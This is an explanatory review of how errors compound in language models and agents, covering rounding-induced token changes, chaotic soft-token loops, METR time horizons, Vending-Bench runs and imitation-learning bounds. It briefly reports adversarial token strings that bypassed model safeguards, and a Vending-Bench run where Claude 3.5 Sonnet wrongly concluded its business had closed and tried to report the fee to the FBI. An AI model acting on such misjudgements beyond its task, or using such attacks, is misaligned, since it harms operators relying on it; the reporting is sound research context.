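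This shows that rounding can decide a near tie almost arbitrarily, but the tie was constructed, so it doesn't show how often rounding decides the outcome in practice. Islam and colleagues also say that such effects explain the 23–31% failure rates reported for multi-agent systems, but they did not run any such system, and those failures could have many other causes.

### How often rounding changes an answer

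Near-ties between a model's top two tokens occur without anyone constructing them. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) examined 19 open models on several collections of text. In BF16, the top two tokens had exactly equal scores at 0.15% to 6.21% of steps, with a median of 1.16%. Exact ties are this common because BF16 scores can take only widely spaced values.

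In *MarginGate*, Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) counted how many tokens changed when five models processed the same request in batches of different sizes. On two sets of maths problems and one of programming tasks, the token changed at between 0.3% and 1.3% of steps. The count stops at the first difference in each text because the tokens after it are based on different preceding text.

Tokens change mostly at steps where the top two scores are close. In an FP16 test of a small model, all 62 changed tokens came from the 4.3% of steps where those scores were less than 0.05 apart (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026, *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*). On another chip, 32,640 steps produced 320 changes in BF16, 45 in FP16 and none in FP32. The typical disturbance was about eight times larger in BF16 than in FP16, as expected from BF16 having three fewer bits of precision.

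A rate measured at one text length or batch size may not hold at another. In a version of this model trained to follow instructions, batching texts of 384 tokens disturbed more than half of the gaps between the top two scores in batches of 8 or 16, but none in batches of 32. With texts of 512 tokens, batching disturbed none of the gaps, so a tester who used only that length would have missed the problem.

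A rare change is more likely to occur somewhere in a long text than in a short one. Yuan and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on 500 maths problems under 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. The model's text varied between combinations for more than 90% of the problems in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

The effect on accuracy was much smaller. Across the 12 combinations, the model's score on those problems had a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point. It was 9 points on AIME'24, but that test has only 30 competition problems, so each answer is worth 3.3 points. A score can also stay the same while answers change, if one becomes right and another becomes wrong.

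Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, counted how many answers changed when the batch changed. Qwen2.5-7B solved 256 school maths problems by writing out its reasoning and always picking the most likely token. Switching from batches of 16 to batches of 8 changed 2.3% of its answers. In three reasoning models that sampled their tokens, changing the batch altered between 10% and 22% of the answers. All 132 of those changes were on problems where the model reached a length limit in at least one run. No answer changed in the 477 cases that finished within the limits both times.

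In ordinary use, rounding often changes the wording of a long text but seldom changes the answer, unless the model reaches its length limit. These results come from open models, mostly with 32 billion parameters or fewer, and the rates may be different for the largest commercial models.

Operators can get rid of this variation if they accept slower runs or higher memory use. Running everything in FP32 roughly doubles both memory use and time, according to Yuan and colleagues. Operators can also use software that always adds in the same order. In a test reported in *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), making one of 11 simultaneous requests repeatable in this way cut the whole system's output from 931 tokens per second to 415. Chu and colleagues recompute only the steps where the choice of token was close, which made the texts of two models fully repeatable while checking 15–19% of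 steps. Repeatable output is no more accurate, but an engineer who can reproduce a failure exactly has a much better chance of tracing it.

### One changed token

Yuan and colleagues recorded the next-word probabilities at a point where two runs of the same prompt diverged. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" had 46.64%, so the program picked "have", and from then on the two runs were continuing different texts.

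Gond and colleagues measured how quickly texts diverge after such a change. They had Llama-3.1-8B write 512 tokens for each of 350 requests, first one request at a time and then in changing batches. The two versions of a text typically began with hundreds of identical tokens. After the first difference, most pairs had almost no further stretch that matched position by position. This measure is strict, because a single inserted word shifts everything after it, and two texts can differ at every position and still make the same argument.

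Chu and colleagues looked for a gradual build-up of error in the vectors that a model stores for earlier tokens and found none. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the difference between the batched run and a reference run stayed flat until the first changed token, then immediately became more than 40 times larger. The other four models showed the same pattern, with jumps of 12 to 82 times. Yuan and colleagues, by contrast, describe tiny errors building up from token to token until the text changes.

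The flat stretch makes sense because picking a token acts as very coarse rounding. If a disturbance is too small to change which token is picked, the next step receives the same token it would have received anyway. At an exact tie, however, even the smallest disturbance can change the pick, and the two candidates may have very different vectors. This step therefore has no finite Lipschitz constant, so the error recursion can't bound the error after it.

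The new text isn't necessarily worse than the old one. "Have" may be as good a word as "know", and both may lead to the same answer. Whether a wrong token makes later tokens more likely to be wrong is a separate question from whether it changes them.

### Feeding back a mixture of tokens

Some recent methods skip picking a single token. In Soft Thinking, the model receives an average of its candidate tokens' vectors, weighted by their probabilities. If the candidates are "know" and "have", each with a probability of one half, the next input is the vector midway between them. Small differences then pass from step to step instead of disappearing, as they do when the program picks one token.

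Jones studied a simplified version of this loop, in which the model repeatedly reads a fixed prompt followed by one such average. In the smallest model, the slopes of one step of the loop are

$$DF=\frac{1}{T}\,\Sigma_p\,J$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian of the network. The temperature $T$ is a number that divides the scores before the model converts them into probabilities, so a higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. $\Sigma_p$ measures how widely the candidate tokens' vectors are spread, weighted by their probabilities. With only two candidates, it is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at a tie and about 0.01 when one candidate has 99%. At the same temperature, a tie therefore magnifies a disturbance about 25 times as much as a clear lead, before the network's own slopes come into it.

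The loop behaved in one of two main ways, depending on the temperature and on a fixed vector that Jones added inside the network. In the periodic regime, it settled into a repeating text, such as "is it is it". In the chaotic regime, it did not settle during the test, and tiny differences grew. The Lyapunov exponent $\lambda$ is the average rate of growth, so a small difference $d$ becomes about $d\,e^{\lambda n}$ after $n$ steps. In one scan, the median exponent of the chaotic settings was 0.30, or growth of about 35% per step. At that rate, a relative rounding difference of $10^{-16}$ reaches 1% after a little over 100 steps.

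Jones then ran 192 chaotic and 192 periodic settings twice each in a 64-bit format, changing only how the software grouped them into batches between runs. The most likely tokens eventually differed between the two runs in 173 of the chaotic settings but only 7 of the periodic ones. When the shapes of the calculations stayed the same, the two runs were identical to the last bit, which confirms that rounding caused the differences. In BF16, runs diverged within one or two steps in both chaotic and periodic settings, so a periodic loop offers little protection when rounding errors start out large.

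The same experiments show how loose a worst-case bound can be. Multiplying together the largest possible stretch at each step would allow differences to grow about 20-fold per step in the chaotic settings, but they grew by 35%. In the periodic settings it would allow 13-fold growth, but the differences shrank. The bound is loose because each step changes the direction of a disturbance, and the next step usually stretches that new direction less than the direction it stretches most. When Jones instead measured the stretch over blocks of 16 steps, the bound correctly indicated whether differences would grow or shrink in 22 of 24 sampled settings, compared with 13 for single steps.

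A chaotic loop doesn't necessarily produce wrong answers. Prompts with chaotic loops had lower accuracy on multiplication problems, but the gap disappeared once Jones controlled for difficulty. When a model used Soft Thinking on school maths problems, changing the batch size changed 21% of its answers, compared with 2.3% with ordinary text. However, that set-up got only 22–30% of the problems right, and 17.6% of its answers still changed when it fed back only the most likely token. The instability may therefore have more to do with how badly the set-up worked than with mixing tokens. The simplified loop also differs from a model that writes an ever longer text, because its prompt is fixed and only one vector changes.

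### Disturbances chosen to be magnified

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has changed slightly to make a network give a wrong output. Unlike rounding errors, these changes are deliberate, and the attacker looks for the directions in which the network magnifies them most. For the prompt about the capital of France, the gains that Islam and colleagues calculated for Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 615 in the most sensitive direction to almost nothing in the least sensitive.

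Changes that are each too small to notice can add up. Suppose a unit sums 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, and an attacker can change each pixel by 0.01. If the attacker raises the pixels with positive weights and lowers the others, the sum rises by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 10. If each pixel instead moved up or down by 0.01 at random, the changes would mostly cancel and typically shift the sum by about 0.1, a hundredth as much.

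Text is harder to change imperceptibly because it is made of discrete words. Attackers can instead search for strings of tokens that have a large effect. Islam and colleagues cite work by Zou and colleagues in which such attacks bypassed language models' safeguards more than 80% of the time. These changes are visible and alter what the model reads, so they are not numerical disturbances in the same sense.

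The worst case also matters more when there is an attacker. A Lipschitz bound usually greatly overestimates the effect of rounding errors, because they rarely point in the worst direction at every stage. But an attacker who can calculate the network's slopes can search for that direction, so a defender who wants a guarantee needs a certified limit on the output that holds for every disturbance of a given size.

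## Compounding when errors are independent

The error recursion tracks how large an error becomes. But many of the things a model writes or does are simply right or wrong, and for these we need the chance that a whole chain of steps comes out right. Compounding is the fall in this chance as the number of fallible steps rises. It happens even without a cascade, in which one error causes another, because a longer chain has more steps that can go wrong.

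### Two readings of one formula

Suppose each step succeeds with probability $p$, whatever happened before it, and a single wrong step ruins the result. Two steps then both succeed with probability $p\times p$, and $t$ steps with probability $p^t$. To find the number of steps at which the chance of success has fallen to some level $s$, set $p^t=s$ and take logarithms of both sides:

$$t\,\ln p=\ln s\quad\Longrightarrow\quad H_s=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

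*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calls $H_s$ the horizon length. When the error rate $e=1-p$ is small, $\ln p$ is close to $-e$, so the half-success horizon is about $0.69/e$, and halving the error rate doubles it.

| Accuracy per step | Success over 100 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |
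| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 |

People usually read this table pessimistically, because a component that is right 99% of the time still fails almost two times in three over a chain of 100 steps. To finish all 100 steps 99% of the time, it can make only about one error in 10,000 steps.

Sinha and colleagues emphasise the opposite reading, that small gains in accuracy per step can make the horizon much longer. Going from 99% to 99.9% would hardly show on a test of single steps, yet it makes the horizon ten times longer. Each doubling of the horizon also requires a smaller gain in accuracy than the last. A half-success horizon of one step needs an accuracy of 50%, two steps need 71%, four need 84%, eight need 92% and sixteen need 96%. Someone who looked only at the accuracies would see progress slowing down while the length of the tasks kept doubling.

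### LeCun's argument that text generators must diverge

In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used the same formula to argue that models which write one token at a time are bound to go wrong in long texts. The argument has four premises:

1. Every token has the same chance $e$ of taking the text outside the set of acceptable answers.
2. The chance at one token doesn't depend on what happened at the others.
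3. A text that has left the set never returns to it.
4. Any such error spoils the whole answer.

It follows from the premises that an answer of $n$ tokens is right with probability $(1-e)^n$, which approaches zero as $n$ grows. With one error per thousand tokens, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be right 37% of the time, and an answer of 10,000 tokens about once in 22,000 attempts. But the argument doesn't specify $e$, so by itself it can't rule out correct answers of any particular length. How well it applies to real models depends on how closely they satisfy the premises, which experiments can test.

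The error rate isn't constant. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. On each turn, the models received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, a model would reach its half-success horizon after 69 turns. The success rate of the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns when it had to answer without writing out its reasoning. Per-turn accuracy dropped during the runs, partly because models make more mistakes when their earlier mistakes are in the input.

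Making a task longer can raise the error rate on its opening steps. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, had the reasoning model Qwen3-8B compute a chain of numbers $x_k=a_kx_{k-1}+b_k$, with the values of $a$ and $b$ listed in the prompt. When the chain had 24 steps, 697 of 800 runs got them all right. When it had 48 steps, only 573 of 800 got the same first 24 right. If the error rate had been constant across the steps of each problem, at least 76% of runs should have completed all 48 steps correctly, but only 72% were still correct after 24. In a follow-up experiment, most of the drop in accuracy came from the longer lists in the prompt, and little from the request for more steps. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, lost 31.5 percentage points of accuracy on the first 48 steps when the chain grew from 48 to 96 steps.

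Errors aren't independent, because steps of the same task share causes, such as a misread instruction or a technique the model never learned. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives an example in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running on GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the agent had had an even chance of success on every task, six independent attempts at a task would all have ended the same way only about 3% of the time.

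The premise that a text never recovers from an error is weakest for agents, since a failed search or an error message often shows them that something went wrong. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, attributes the growth in what agents can do mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. If an agent repairs a share $r$ of its errors before they do damage, its effective error rate is $e(1-r)$. For an agent that errs on 1% of steps, repairing nine errors out of ten lengthens the horizon from 69 steps to 693, the same as for an agent that errs on 0.1% of steps and repairs none. In recorded runs, the share of errors that agents recover from varies a great deal.

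Many errors are also harmless, like a wrong release date in the Apple Remote run, and a changed token often alters only the wording. The $t$ in $p^t$ should therefore count only the steps the result depends on, which may be far fewer than the tokens.

All four premises are false as general claims. Long outputs are more reliable than LeCun's formula implies when models recover from errors or the errors are harmless, and less reliable when error rates rise with length. The formula is still useful as a baseline, because a departure from it shows that something besides independent errors is affecting the results.

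### Half-lives in human time

Real tasks aren't divided into equal steps, so METR measures their length by how long a skilled person takes. It pays experts to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs each agent several times on every task and fits a curve to the agent's success rate against the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures task difficulty rather than how long the agent takes, and an agent usually works several times faster than the person did.

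Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report METR's latest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The longest horizon in March 2025 was about an hour, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models do less well where success is a matter of judgment.

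The philosopher Toby Ord connected these horizons to the compounding formula in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If an agent has the same small chance of a fatal error in every minute of human work, its success rate falls exponentially with task length, as the number of atoms in a radioactive sample falls with time. Statisticians call this chance per minute the hazard. With a constant hazard and a 50% horizon of $h$, the success rate on a task of length $t$ is

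$$S(t)=2^{-t/h},\qquad\text{so}\qquad H_s=h\,\frac{\ln s}{\ln 0.5}$$

The 50% horizon is then the agent's half-life. Its 80% horizon is 0.32 times as long, and its 99% horizon is 0.0145 times as long. For a model with a half-life of 27 hours, that gives about 8.7 hours at 80% and 23 minutes at 99%. Someone who needs near-certain success could delegate only tasks that short, even though the same model has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person more than three working days.

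METR also estimates 80% horizons directly, and they are shorter than a constant hazard implies. Wikipedia's *METR* lists these estimates up to February 2026. The last column here shows the result of applying Ord's ratio to each 50% horizon.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon with a constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (April 2025) | 2 h 1 min | 24 min | 39 min |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 h 34 min | 32 min | 1 h 9 min |
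| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 h 34 min | 55 min | 2 h 7 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min | 3 h 51 min |

If a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours had the same ratio of 80% horizon to 50% horizon as Claude Opus 4.6, its 80% horizon would be about 2.6 hours, not the 8.7 hours expected from a constant half-life. Success rates fall early and then flatten out, so the agents fail more often on short tasks and less often on long ones than a constant half-life predicts.

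Several analysts concluded that an agent's hazard declines as it gets further into a task. Zhao cites Hamilton, who fitted a Weibull curve, $S(t)=\exp\{-(t/c)^{\kappa}\}$, where $c$ sets the time scale. The hazard is constant when $\kappa=1$ and falls over time when $\kappa<1$. Hamilton found $\kappa$ values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. Ord gave up the half-life hypothesis in 2026, writing that "AI agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate / half-life".

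The choice of curve matters most at high reliability. For a 50% horizon of 27 hours, Hamilton's range of $\kappa$ gives an 80% horizon between 4 and 8 hours, but a 99% horizon between 84 seconds and 15 minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

### Why a falling curve doesn't show a falling hazard

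A success curve compares different tasks at different lengths, so its shape reflects both what happens within a task and how tasks differ. Suppose an agent can't do 15% of the tasks of any length, because they need something it lacks, and has a constant hazard on the rest. Its success rate is $0.85\times2^{-t/h}$, where $h$ is now the half-life on the tasks it can do. This falls to 80% at $0.087h$ and to 50% at $0.77h$, so the 80% horizon is about 11% of the 50% horizon. That is close to Claude Opus 4.6's ratio of 10%, even though the hazard in this example never declines during any task.

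Zhao proves more generally that, with the kind of curve METR fits, tasks with different but constant hazards could have produced the whole curve whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. All four models in the table meet this condition. If the ratio is strictly below a quarter, hazards that fall or rise during a task could also have produced the curve, and more data of the same kind would not show which explanation is right.

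Repeated attempts at the same task give more information. Suppose that each task has its own constant hazard and that long tasks have the same mix of hazards as short ones. For four attempts at a task to succeed, all four must avoid a fatal error, so together they face four times the hazard of one attempt. The task length at which all four succeed half the time should then be exactly a quarter of the ordinary horizon, however much the tasks differ. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which it was only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. Attempts at the same task had the same outcome more often than constant hazards allow, which points to a hazard that rises during a task, the opposite of what the curves seemed to show.

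That inference treats the first hour of a ten-hour task as if it were a one-hour task, but Zhao's experiments with chains of numbers found that the opening steps are harder when the task is longer. Those experiments also allow a more direct test, because Zhao could check every step of a run. In the 48-step runs, the share still correct at the end was about 50 percentage points lower than a constant hazard estimated from the first 24 steps would have produced. The hazard clearly rose in this artificial task, but it remains unknown whether it also rises when an agent spends the equivalent of a day on a piece of software.

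Human time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty grows steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly grew between 2 and 30 minutes, whereas a constant hazard per minute would make a model far more likely to fail a 30-minute task than a 2-minute one. Moving a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

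The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. So the 27-hour figure is rough, and the growth rate is better established than the horizons themselves.

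METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI figures showing that the company's agents complete 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks staff delegate to them. If a typical task takes three hours, the half-life is about 2.7 hours, a tenth of METR's best figure. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates the 80% horizon for such internal work at roughly 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, whereas an extrapolation from METR's data gave 26.7 hours.

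Naam is right that benchmark horizons don't carry over to delegated work, but an 80% horizon is a poor summary of a mixed workload. If more than a fifth of the delegated tasks are impossible as specified, the success rate can't reach 80% at any task length, even if the agent completes all the others. OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs trained models. These separate rates are more useful than an average to a manager who knows which kind of task they are delegating.

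### Runs that go well and runs that derail

The curve $p^t$ is smooth only as an average over many runs. Each run either contains a fatal error or doesn't, so even a constant hazard gives a mixture of complete successes and complete failures. If errors instead caused small losses that added up, most runs would end with similar results. For example, if an agent made 1,000 decisions and each had an independent 1% chance of costing a dollar, nearly every run would lose between 4 and 16 dollars.

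In Vending-Bench, a test that Andon Labs published in 2025, an agent runs a simulated vending machine business. It orders stock, sets prices and pays a small daily fee. Each task is easy on its own. A full run can take more than 20 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most of their runs, but every model had some runs that collapsed. Typically the agent misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order, then got stuck in a loop of irrelevant actions and rarely recovered. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided that the business had closed, saw that the daily fee was still being charged, and tried to report the charge to the FBI as a crime.

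Those models are now old, and current ones may derail much less often. The pattern still matters because no single run resembles the average. An owner who knows only that the machines earn a moderate profit on average can't tell whether they all do moderately well or most do well and a few go bankrupt.

Andon Labs found no clear link between the collapses and when the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, filled up. Chen and colleagues' July 2026 survey of agents on long tasks distinguishes a task's horizon, the number of decisions it requires in sequence, from the context window, which is a property of the model. An agent can lose coherence, meaning that its actions stop following a single consistent plan, while its window still has plenty of room.

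*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) describes the same kind of breakdown in web agents, which completed 40–50% of short tasks but fewer than 10% when the same tasks came inside a longer history. The agents mostly lost track of the objective and repeated useless actions. Albayaydh and colleagues conclude from 27 papers that failure compounds non-linearly with length. That is consistent with a constant error rate, since $p^t$ is also non-linear in $t$. The web agents are better evidence against a constant rate, because the tasks stayed the same and only the history around them grew.

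An operator who sees only a 50% success rate can't tell whether retrying will help. If attempts fail independently, a second attempt raises the chance of at least one success to 75%. If the agent always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half, a second attempt adds nothing. Real results fall in between. Ajeya Cotra of METR reported in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, but only 4 of them reliably. Retrying could therefore help on ten of the tasks, if someone can tell a good result from a bad one. Checking smaller pieces of the work can help much more, and one system completed more than a million steps without an error by voting on every step.

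Chen and colleagues leave open whether any general theory can predict how reliable an agent will be on long tasks. The compounding formula does not provide one because it assumes a constant error rate, while the rate in real runs depends on the task, the length of the input and the mistakes already in that input.

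## Errors that make further errors more likely

A mistake can put a system in a situation unlike anything in its training data, where it makes more mistakes. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows this with the racing game Super Tux Kart. A person drove laps of a track that floats in space, and a program learned to copy the person's steering from the game's images. Training on more laps didn't make the program fall off less often. The laps were all very similar and hardly showed how to steer back from the edge, so the program had little to copy when it drifted there.

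Imitation learning uses an expert's decisions to teach a system how to act. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, trains only on recordings of the expert. Language models start out in much the same way, by learning to predict the next token of text that people wrote. When they generate text, they predict from their own earlier tokens instead, and researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

Ross and colleagues also measured a simple case of exposure bias. Their program read handwritten words one letter at a time, using the previous letter as a clue. It got 83.6% of letters right when trained only on correct previous letters, and 85.5% when training included its own guesses. Without the clue, it got 82%. The difference is small partly because the previous letter is only a small part of the input, whereas a kart's position depends entirely on the steering so far.

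### Why the cost can grow with the square of the length

Suppose a task has $T$ steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and the program chooses a different action from the expert's in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the situations that the expert gets into. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that

$$J(\text{program})\le J(\text{expert})+\varepsilon T^2$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost. With $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $T=100$, the program can cost up to 10 more than the expert. If each mistake cost one step and had no further effect, the extra cost would be only $\varepsilon T=0.1$. Doubling the length doubles this smaller figure but quadruples the bound.

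The program is in the same situations as the expert until its first mistake. The chance that it has made a mistake by any given step can't exceed the sum of the chances at the steps so far, which is at most $\varepsilon T$. The proof assumes that a mistake leads to the highest possible cost, 1, at every remaining step. Each of the $T$ steps therefore adds at most $\varepsilon T$ to the expected cost, so the total added is at most $\varepsilon T^2$.

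*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives a more exact calculation. The first mistake comes at step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$, and a program that never recovers then loses $T-t+1$ steps. In the example, the expected loss is 4.9 steps, about half the bound, because the program usually completes part of the task before its first mistake.

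Errors can grow quadratically, as in an example by Kääriäinen that Ross and colleagues cite. A program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. If it errs once in 1,000 items when given the correct previous item, it makes about 4.7 mistakes in 100 items when it has to rely on its own predictions.

Rajaraman and colleagues proved that no learning method can avoid quadratic growth in every case, even if it can ask the expert questions while it practises. Their proof uses tasks in which the learner faces situations it never met in training and nothing it learned elsewhere helps. It can only guess, and a wrong guess can ruin the rest of the run.

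### How DAgger collects corrections

DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", is the method that Ross and colleagues proposed for giving the program examples of recovery. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

1. Record the expert and train a program on the recordings.
2. Let the program act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations, and add the answers to the data.
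4. Train a new program on all the data so far, and repeat from step 2.
5. Keep the program that does best in testing.

Each round of DAgger on the kart track used one lap, or about 1,000 examples. After five rounds the program almost never fell off the track, and after 15 it never did. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned program often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them. DAgger's data included moments when Mario was stuck, so later programs learned to get free.

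If the program errs at rate $\varepsilon$ in the situations it gets into itself, the bound on its extra cost becomes $u\varepsilon T$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With $u=5$, the bound in the earlier example falls from 10 to 0.5. But if one wrong action can ruin the whole run, $u$ is as large as $T$ and the bound is quadratic in $T$ again. A low error rate may also be harder to achieve in the program's situations than in the expert's, and the method needs an expert available to answer questions.

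### When length stops mattering

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that behaviour cloning can do much better than the quadratic bound suggests, without corrections from an expert. This version of behaviour cloning trains with the logarithmic loss, which is also the usual loss for language models. The loss at each step is minus the logarithm of the probability that the program gave to the expert's action. The sum of these losses over a run is minus the logarithm of the probability of the expert's whole sequence of actions, so training makes entire runs likely.

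Suppose there are $n$ recorded runs and $|\Pi|$ candidate programs, and the total reward for a run is between 0 and $R$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the program's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

$$\frac{8R\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The bound on the shortfall doesn't depend on the length of the task. With a million candidates, 10,000 runs and $\delta=0.05$, the shortfall is at most 1.4% of $R$, whether a run has ten steps or ten thousand.

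This is consistent with the quadratic bound, which covers the worst case, where mistakes are spread over as many runs as possible. Suppose 1,000 runs of 100 steps contain 100 mistakes in total, so $\varepsilon=0.001$. If every mistake falls in a different run, 10% of runs contain a mistake, and the average loss can approach 10 steps. If all 100 fall in the same run, only 0.1% of runs contain a mistake, and the average loss is 0.1 steps. Foster and colleagues bound the chance that a run contains any disagreement with the expert, instead of adding up the chances at each step.

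If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, then $R=T$ and the shortfall grows in proportion to length. The result also depends on three assumptions:

- **The candidates include the expert.** Some setting of the program's parameters must reproduce the expert's behaviour exactly.
- **The steps share parameters.** If each step had its own parameters, $\ln|\Pi|$ would grow with $T$ and bring back the missing factor. This is why the result is compatible with the lower bound that Rajaraman and colleagues proved.
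- **The expert is consistent.** If the expert sometimes acts differently in the same situation, the number of runs needed can again grow with the square of the length.

Transformers meet the assumption about parameters, since they use the same ones for every token. But people don't always write the same next word after the same text, and no model reproduces human writing exactly. In Foster and colleagues' experiments, the shortfall didn't grow with length for a simulated walking robot or an Atari game. For text generation it was largely independent of length, though the results were less clear. Foster and colleagues warn that theories like theirs are still too coarse to capture some of the instability that practitioners see.

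### Why steering is harder than choosing words

A program can match an expert exactly when it chooses among a few buttons, but it can only come close when it chooses a steering angle. If the expert picks 10° and the program picks 10.01°, that counts as a disagreement. This happens at almost every step, so a bound based on the chance of any disagreement is useless.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proved that the errors of a program trained to imitate an expert can grow exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even if the system being controlled is stable, both on its own and under the expert's control, meaning that the effects of a disturbance die away. The theorem covers programs whose actions vary smoothly with the current state, with at most some random noise that doesn't depend on that state.

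The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert, and recordings that don't contain enough information to tell which system is real. Sending no commands would be safe in both, but it wouldn't imitate the expert. A program that imitates the expert makes at least one of the two systems unstable, because its reactions push $L$, the stretch factor in the earlier error recursion, above 1. If $L$ is 1.2, an error of 0.001 grows to about 9 in 50 steps. When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a system of this kind, sending no commands eventually gave smaller errors than any of the learned programs.

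*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses two remedies. With action chunking, the program chooses several actions at once and carries them out without measuring the results in between. It can't react to its own small errors during that time, so they fade if the system is stable by itself. Many robots meet this condition because a simple controller keeps them close to the position the program requests.

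Simchowitz and colleagues show that if a system isn't stable by itself, no method that learns only from ordinary recordings of an expert can always avoid exponential growth in error. Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the expert's actions during some of the recordings, so the data include the expert's responses to being slightly off course. Like DAgger, this provides examples of recovery, but it doesn't require repeated rounds of questions to the expert. On a simulated running robot, adding enough noise worked about as well as more complicated methods that use several rounds.

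| Setting | Growth of the error with length $T$ |
|---|---|
| Cloning with a fixed error rate per step | Up to $T^2$ |
| DAgger, if single mistakes are cheap to repair | $T$ |
| Cloning with logarithmic loss, under the three assumptions | $T$, or none if the total reward is capped |
| Smooth cloning with continuous actions | Exponential in the worst case |

Language models choose from a fixed list of tokens, so the exponential result doesn't apply to them directly. The other theorems don't settle whether these models make more errors after their own mistakes, which is a question for experiments.

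### Injecting mistakes into a model's history

Sinha and colleagues tested this with their running-total task, scoring each turn only on whether the model added the new word's number correctly. If the model's last total was 40 and the next word is worth 25, 65 counts as correct even if 40 was itself wrong. An earlier mistake therefore doesn't automatically make later turns wrong, yet accuracy per turn still fell as the runs went on.

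Accuracy may have fallen because the input gets longer with every turn, or because it contains more of the model's mistakes. Both happen together in an ordinary run. To separate their effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format and controlled what share were wrong. They then compared accuracy at turn 100 across histories of equal length with different numbers of errors.

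Even when the history contained no errors, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the first turn, which is an effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the share of injected errors rose. This second effect is self-conditioning, a model's tendency to make more mistakes when its own earlier mistakes are in its input.

Larger models were much less affected by length. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy still fell as the injected error rate rose. One possible explanation is that language models learn from examples in their input. This is normally useful, but a history full of wrong sums may lead them to produce more wrong sums, and larger models are better at continuing a pattern.

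The effect disappeared in the Qwen3 models when they reasoned before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning trains these models to produce correct answers instead of likely continuations. They also point out that the software removed earlier reasoning from the input, and that the new reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers.

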